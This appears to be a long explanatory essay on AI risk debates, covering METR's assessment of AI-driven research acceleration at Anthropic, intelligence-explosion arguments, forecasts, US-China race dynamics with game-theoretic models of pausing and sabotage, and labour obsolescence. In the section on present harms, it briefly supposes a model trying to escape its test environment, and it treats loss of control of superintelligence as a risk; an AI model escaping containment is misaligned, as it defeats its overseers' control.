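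In its criticism of the Sanders–Casar bill, Reason cited METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR relied mainly on a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as it did in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

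Sceptics can point to how widely METR's estimates of the acceleration varied, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is partly an illusion. The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Zvi says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

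Anthropic also had the right to remove anything confidential from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details would show others how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the data they would most like to see.

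Even so, these findings suggest that companies are doing more than talking about self-improvement. AI is already helping to build its successors and is probably making a large difference, though people still run the process. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the gain comes from using AI as a research assistant, but METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

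### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling, though it may sound modest, implies something much larger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods.

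Suppose computing power and better methods each normally contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power grows no faster than usual, doubling the total to four requires better methods to contribute three units, so research output must triple.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so making three times as many discoveries requires nine times as much labour if the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. With less demanding assumptions, she estimates that it requires about four to nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster, so she raises her estimate to about ten times.

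Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff figure comes partly from informal polls and Cotra's would fall sharply if the true acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly double the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the increase. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR was more restrained in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

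### Whether research can feed on itself

None of this shows that the acceleration will continue. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that its supporters must back with correspondingly strong evidence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among the sceptics who think arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth.

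His main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, AI systems might have to do ever more work just to keep progress steady.

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, answer with a measure called r, the "returns to research effort". Roughly, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort adds more than enough AI researchers to double effort again, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

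Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that the estimates come from limited data and simplified models. They also say that the gains from automation have "not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

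Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a research project instantly, but people still have to do the last tenth at their old speed. The project then goes ten times faster. To speed it up further, companies would have to automate the last tenth, and nobody knows which tasks will end up in it. The evidence on computing power is mixed. Self-improvement through software alone could stall if researchers need ever larger experiments to learn what works in ever larger models. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but changed its mind several times as it received more information.

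Thorstad's remaining objection concerns what improvement means. The ratings of chess programs have risen at a roughly steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, which suggests that each equal gain in intelligence takes more effort than the last. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially if measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. So the chess record doesn't show whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly.

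### How fast an explosion could go

Ord's own contribution limits the most dramatic version of the hypothesis. Economists often model self-improvement with an equation in which the rate of progress depends on present ability, A:

dA/dt = kA^r

The r in this equation is a different quantity from the one Chan and colleagues estimate, though the threshold is again 1. When r equals 1, ability grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. When r is above 1, ability reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

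The equation treats feedback as continuous, but a company has to finish one model before that model can help build the next. Ord calls the time needed to finish each model the generation time. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to ability, however large, so ability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

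He proves that a singularity requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, and improvements that add up without limit. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they would not produce a singularity.

Ord thinks companies are very unlikely to reduce the time between generations of AI to almost zero. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can currently take three months or more, although companies can improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Ord expects growth to speed up as machines replace people in AI development, settle at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

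This is only limited reassurance, because hardly anyone expected literal infinity. If companies cut the generation time to one month and each generation doubled ability, ability would multiply by 4,096 in a year. Regulators would find that no easier to handle than a singularity. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times so that these can be watched. A rising growth rate would not prove that a singularity was coming, because growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 after that can continue without ever leading to one.

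### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The METR report moved some forecasts by years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, published new estimates five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that a company would find harder to lose than all its human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence.

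The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for caution, though it doesn't favour the sceptics. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied three months later. The group has recently underestimated the pace of progress, but forecasts that change this much with each new measurement could easily change again.

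In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that others are overreacting. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave later dates, and a panel the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that spring gave much later ones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
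| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in predicted dates. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a lower bar than beating the top experts at virtually everything, yet its panel expected this more than 20 years later. The panel answered before the METR report and Astra, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's dates are therefore probably too late, but no one can determine the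 right date from a benchmark.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The second criticism is that the debate has the wrong priorities. After the pause letter of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few firms. On this view, a person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm needs help now, and work on hypothetical machines takes time away from helping her.

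In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk makes people less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then said how much various risks worried them.

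The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They consistently cared more about these immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Gebru and Bender's complaint is also about institutions. Survey respondents can give every risk the highest score, but when a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings, each day it spends on superintelligence leaves one fewer for credit scoring. Reading a few headlines once is also different from seeing years of news coverage.

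Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models. More than 100 organizations complained in an open letter that it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. But without the fear of catastrophe the summit might not have happened at all, and having no summit would not have helped the people AI was already harming. To find out whether concern about extinction takes attention away from other AI issues, someone would have to measure how the hearings, staff and enforcement budgets for those issues changed after extinction became prominent, and compare the results with those from countries where it didn't.

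Warnings about existential risk also seem unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues, because they move so few people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that harms close to home, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raised concern more effectively. They write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. Several of them work for organizations that run or study such campaigns, so they had a practical reason to find out whether the messages work.

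Many remedies would address both the present harms of AI and the dangers of superintelligence. Outside audits and incident reporting could catch a biased hiring system as well as a model that tries to escape its test environment. The two concerns conflict more when a law covers only the largest models, because the algorithm that refuses someone a loan is usually small and cheap.

### Warnings as advertising

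The third criticism is that frightening warnings may help to sell the product, as sceptics suspect in the case of the share offerings. The warnings could also make its makers look indispensable, because if only a few laboratories understand the danger, governments have to consult them. Companies can also argue that regulating them would let China win.

AI companies use the prospect of self-improvement as a selling point. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the website of a start-up called Recursive, which promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors on an earnings call in October 2026 that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up the company's work further over the next year.

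Warnings of extinction, unlike promises of speed, can put investors off. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. American law makes companies liable for false statements in such documents, which gives the claim more weight than a post on X. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a filing so that shareholders can't complain later.

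The argument also fails to explain why some people issue warnings that lose them money. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, has pledged to donate his shares in the company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The academics who signed the September paper with Pachocki and Clark include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, neither of whom sells language models. Some people outside the companies do have a financial interest in the warnings, since a charity that warns of extinction would struggle to raise money if donors stopped believing in the danger. But they have no interest in making Anthropic or OpenAI look good, and many of them want to shut down the companies' main projects.

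The motives behind a claim are a poor guide to whether it is true. They are a good reason to discount Anthropic's claim that its AI completes 26 per cent of research, because the company chose the measure and used its own model to do the marking. But they have no bearing on a proof that volunteers checked with independent software, and they bear only indirectly on METR's estimate.

A sincere forecast can still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton was presumably sincere when he told hospitals to stop training radiologists, who are still needed. Many people joined the AI laboratories because they already expected superintelligence, so a worried employee may have held that belief before starting the job instead of forming it there.

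## Is there a race, and does it make safety worse?

Companies can race to build superintelligence even if the sceptics are right and there turns out to be no such thing. Rivalry between AI companies is easy to document. It is much less clear whether China is racing the United States to build superintelligence, although American companies and officials have talked of such a race for years.

### How often the lead changes hands

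The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until early 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures are for models, so some of the changes may be a company's new model overtaking its older one.

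No company has yet made its lead permanent, as one would expect in ordinary competition between software companies. But because leads are short, a company that delayed its best model for a safety check would risk losing its lead. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a competitor would probably overtake a company that held back its best model for that long.

The companies are also spending heavily to stay in front. Meta alone expects to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of the year. The companies clearly expect large rewards from better models, though not necessarily a single winner.

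### Safety work under competition

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when the company had no close rival. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4 and may have needed less testing, but a week leaves little time to fix any problems testers find.

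Competition has also changed the companies' written rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change it makes under the clause. In 2026, for a similar reason, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop.

But both companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, during the same competition, so rivalry doesn't make them give up on safety altogether. It seems to make them less willing to do safety work that takes a long time or that no accident has yet forced on them.

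Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see a similar pressure in military AI. They argue that AI companies and some safety organizations use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for deciding how much risk a society should accept, during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he recommended a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people. An AI project with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone would exceed that ceiling by a factor of 100.

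Starr's example suggests that a country can compete hard and still set strict limits, although his ceiling applied to power stations and the arms race was in bombs.

### How Washington came to see a race with China

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces what happened next. Liu draws on it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. People warn of losing to China when arguing for a wide range of policies.

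| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment |
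| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a Californian bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules |

Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Other people who warned of a race also benefited from doing so. Scale AI, the company that Alexandr Wang ran before he joined Meta, won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

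Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that the United States keeps its lead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both can appeal to the race because they disagree about what winning means. If it means reaching AGI first, selling chips to China helps a rival, but if the aim is for most of the world to use American technology, as Trump's former adviser David Sacks put it, refusing to sell them looks like giving up customers.

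Liu discloses that her publication's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's export controls. She criticizes the centres' influence anyway, which counts in her favour.

The race has affected safety rules fairly directly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025, for example, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

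Abiri argues that sacrificing safety makes sense only if it produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow companies down, and if moving faster makes the country more secure. He doubts all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, according to figures from early 2025, and he sees no point in giving up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts a few months. People who expect an intelligence explosion would reply that a few months might be enough. Abiri's claim that good rules can speed up innovation is shakier, because much of the research behind it is about environmental regulation. A car company forced to redesign its engine may end up with a better one, but that doesn't shorten a two-month safety test.

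### What China has planned and built

The story of a race could be true even if it benefits the people who tell it, so China's actions are a better test. Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The strategy aims to get factories, hospitals and other workplaces to use AI, chiefly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a definite endpoint.

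China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" towards AGI, a much weaker commitment than the Manhattan Project that some Americans want. Governments do hide weapons programmes, so public plans alone can't show whether China is racing to superintelligence. But a state project to reach it would probably need to bring together a large share of the country's best chips, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do that.

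Several Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba is the strongest counterexample to the view that China only wants useful tools. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). That is well under half of what Meta may spend in 2026.

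Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, both think that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. A government that took them seriously might invest in robots.

Chinese models are nonetheless close behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimates the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI lent this some support in October 2026, when it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest downloadable model at hacking, was about that far behind the best closed models. But a small gap is weak evidence of an attempt to overtake, because a company that learns from the leader can stay close with much less effort than leading takes.

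The difference in computing power is much larger. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the discrepancy is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

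The shortage of chips makes China's intentions harder to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and few advanced chips. If that is the main reason for China's approach, a better supply of chips could change it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the evidence fits a country that wants strong AI and follows the frontier closely, but has not organized itself to reach superintelligence first.

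### The talks since September 2026

The two governments have also started talking. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names mean the same thing, since Trump now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

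On 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip controls only days before, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

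Trump went further after returning home, telling reporters on 20 November that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the meeting included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how the other could check. A general who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets in an hour is technically taking part, but has little time to consider each one.

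These steps are small, but they are relevant to the argument about whether to race, because two governments that warn each other about accidents have at least accepted that some AI failures would hurt them both.

### Why even the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race could push the leading team to take enormous risks. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first.

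A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now let everyone know that the leader's capability is greater than its nearest rival's by an amount Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the rival can do one of two things:

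- It can give way. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the rival expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, and that is what it expects to get.

Overtaking gains the rival nothing as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If its lead, Δ, is at least e, it can take every precaution and still win.

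With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The leader takes these risks only because the rival could overtake it, though the rival does not do so in either case.

A longer lead also helps. Doubling it to 0.4 while enmity stays at 1 gives the same 60 per cent probability of disaster. But a policy that lengthens the lead can also increase enmity, as American chip controls might. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of disaster would rise from 60 to 67 per cent.

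Knowing more about rivals' progress can also make disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues model two teams that are sworn enemies, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, it rises to 67 per cent, because the leader can often see that its rival is close behind. With five fully informed teams, it is 83 per cent. Inspectors who counted chips to enforce a treaty would also tell each side how close the other was. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams able to make agreements could escape the race to the bottom, so the inspections might still be worthwhile.

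The alarming percentages depend on strong assumptions. No team can refuse to build, perfect safety is available to any team willing to go slowly enough, and each reduction in safety adds the same amount of speed. Most importantly, enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That might be true of two companies whose worst case is bankruptcy, but it is an odd assumption about two governments if the disaster is human extinction. If Chinese leaders thought an American victory would be a tenth as bad as extinction, enmity would be 0.1, and a team leading by 0.2 could be completely safe and still win.

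### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Opponents of a moratorium often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues, who review this work, add that a model by Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation connects the two dilemmas. In that model, states' choices depend partly on what they believe about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive.

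A small example shows how the same race can be either. Suppose two evenly matched states each value their own safe victory at 1, the other's safe victory at 0, and a loss of control at −5. A state that races while its rival pauses is sure to win. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. Only racing carries a risk that the winner loses control of its AI.

| What the two states do | Value to your state if the risk is 5% | Value if the risk is 20% |
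|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You race, your rival pauses | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Both race | 0.23 | −0.6 |
| You pause, your rival races | −0.25 | −1 |

If the winner has a 5 per cent risk of losing control of its superintelligence, a country should race whether or not its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, it should pause if its rival pauses and race only if its rival races, so this is a trust dilemma. The switch from one to the other comes at about 8 per cent. Two advisers could therefore agree about China, the value of winning and how terrible a loss of control would be, yet give a president opposite advice because one thinks the winner is more likely to keep control.

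Roussel and colleagues take the reverse approach to the same question. They assume that a state that races has a 15 per cent risk of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and calculate how bad losing control would have to be for pausing to be the better choice. A pause in their model is temporary, so a state that pauses can still finish first.

For two evenly matched states, with a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both states race. Above that, both can pause if they trust each other. Above about 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other keeps going, because a careful state would still have an 18 per cent chance of finishing first and preventing a careless victory.

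The result is less reassuring when one state is clearly ahead. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states behave alike, it should pause once losing control would be about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The state behind should pause only when that ratio is above about 3.6. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the other state races, which is close to what opponents of an American pause fear China would do.

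For any government, the loss from human extinction would presumably be far more than 8.9 times the value of winning. If so, the model suggests that a pause would be easy, yet no government has chosen one, most likely because governments don't believe the 15 per cent figure. Trump, who called fear of AI a hoax in September, plainly didn't believe it. The paper cites growing official concern, including Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

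Other reasons for caution are that the paper has not been peer reviewed and that two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium. The model also treats each country as a single player with one decision to make. A president who faces voters in two years may care more about a stock market fall this autumn than about a danger in ten years, even if a pause would be better for the country.

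### Deterrence by sabotage

A third possibility is that states restrain each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might first hack the project to spoil its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would have much to gain from starting. Schmidt and Wang had both promoted the race with China earlier. In January 2025, Wang took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

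The proposal's great attraction is that nobody needs to trust anyone else. Large data centres are also good targets, since they stay in one place and use enormous amounts of electricity.

It is hard to know when to sabotage a rival's project. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an obvious attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the only visible sign may be a data centre that looks much like the others. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems as they count planes and missiles, and that assessments of what these systems can do are often wrong. A nervous government might attack a project that was designing medicines, or wait too long because it missed a decisive improvement in software.

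Secrecy is also dangerous because a side that didn't know a cyberattack had crippled its systems might enter a crisis believing it was stronger than it was. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Rendall and colleagues also describe fears that superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. But a government that merely feared losing its deterrent could become dangerously quick to use its nuclear weapons.

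The need for sabotage also depends on whether governments expect the winner to stay in control of its superintelligence. If both governments were convinced that whoever won would probably lose control, each would have a selfish reason to stop, and threats would mainly serve to punish cheating. A government would have to rely much more on sabotage if it thought its rival would win and stay in control, because the rival would then have the most to gain from pressing on and might accept a fight over its data centres.

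### How the story could start the race

In the Armstrong model, a leader becomes more reckless as enmity grows, and talk of a race to dominate the world tends to increase enmity. A Chinese official who reads that America seeks "unchallenged" technological dominance has a reason to ask for a national superintelligence project, even if nobody in Beijing wanted one before. Once the project exists, Americans can cite it as proof that they have to hurry.

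There are early signs of a race. Transformer reported that when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan's language about a race made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Similarly, when Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, American conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. American chip controls have also given Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply, and Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy.

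Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. "Fiction" is too strong for the companies, which are plainly competing, and for China, where Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. The idea has also been slow to come true. Americans have warned of a race since 2017, but nine years later China's main AI strategy still focuses on using AI in the economy.

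That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others. If Beijing then began gathering its best chips for a single project, Americans would take this as proof that they had been right about the race all along, and it would be very hard to show that their warnings had helped cause the project.

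## Would superintelligence make human work worthless?

Economic obsolescence is the first fear listed in the Statement on Superintelligence. It could happen even if a superintelligence did exactly what its owners wanted, because the system could still do most people's jobs for less than those people need to live on.

Human labour becomes obsolete when it no longer earns a living, so it could be obsolete even in a country with full employment, if wages were 50 cents an hour. Displacement is different because technology takes over some jobs while others appear. Booking websites displaced many travel agents, but a travel agent could retrain as a nurse. If human labour became obsolete, machines would do nursing more cheaply too, along with every other job she could learn.

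Superintelligence alone might not make human work worthless. As the Statement defines it, superintelligence has to outperform people only at cognitive tasks, so without good robots, plumbers would still have work. If it cost $1,000 an hour to run, most accountants would too. But machines that merely matched ordinary workers at every job could make labour obsolete if they were cheap.

### Why economists usually expect new work

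Economists' usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who is also the fastest typist in her hospital would still hire a typist, because typing would take time away from operating.

When tractors took over ploughing, farm workers' children went into factories and offices to do things that tractors couldn't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that people stayed in work and real wages rose through earlier waves of invention because human ability is general.

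The typist keeps her job only because the surgeon's time is scarce. If the hospital could make copies of the surgeon for $2 an hour, some would operate and others would type, and the hospital would pay the typist no more than $2 an hour. So the usual expectation fails if machines become as general as people and computing becomes so plentiful that using it for dull jobs costs very little.

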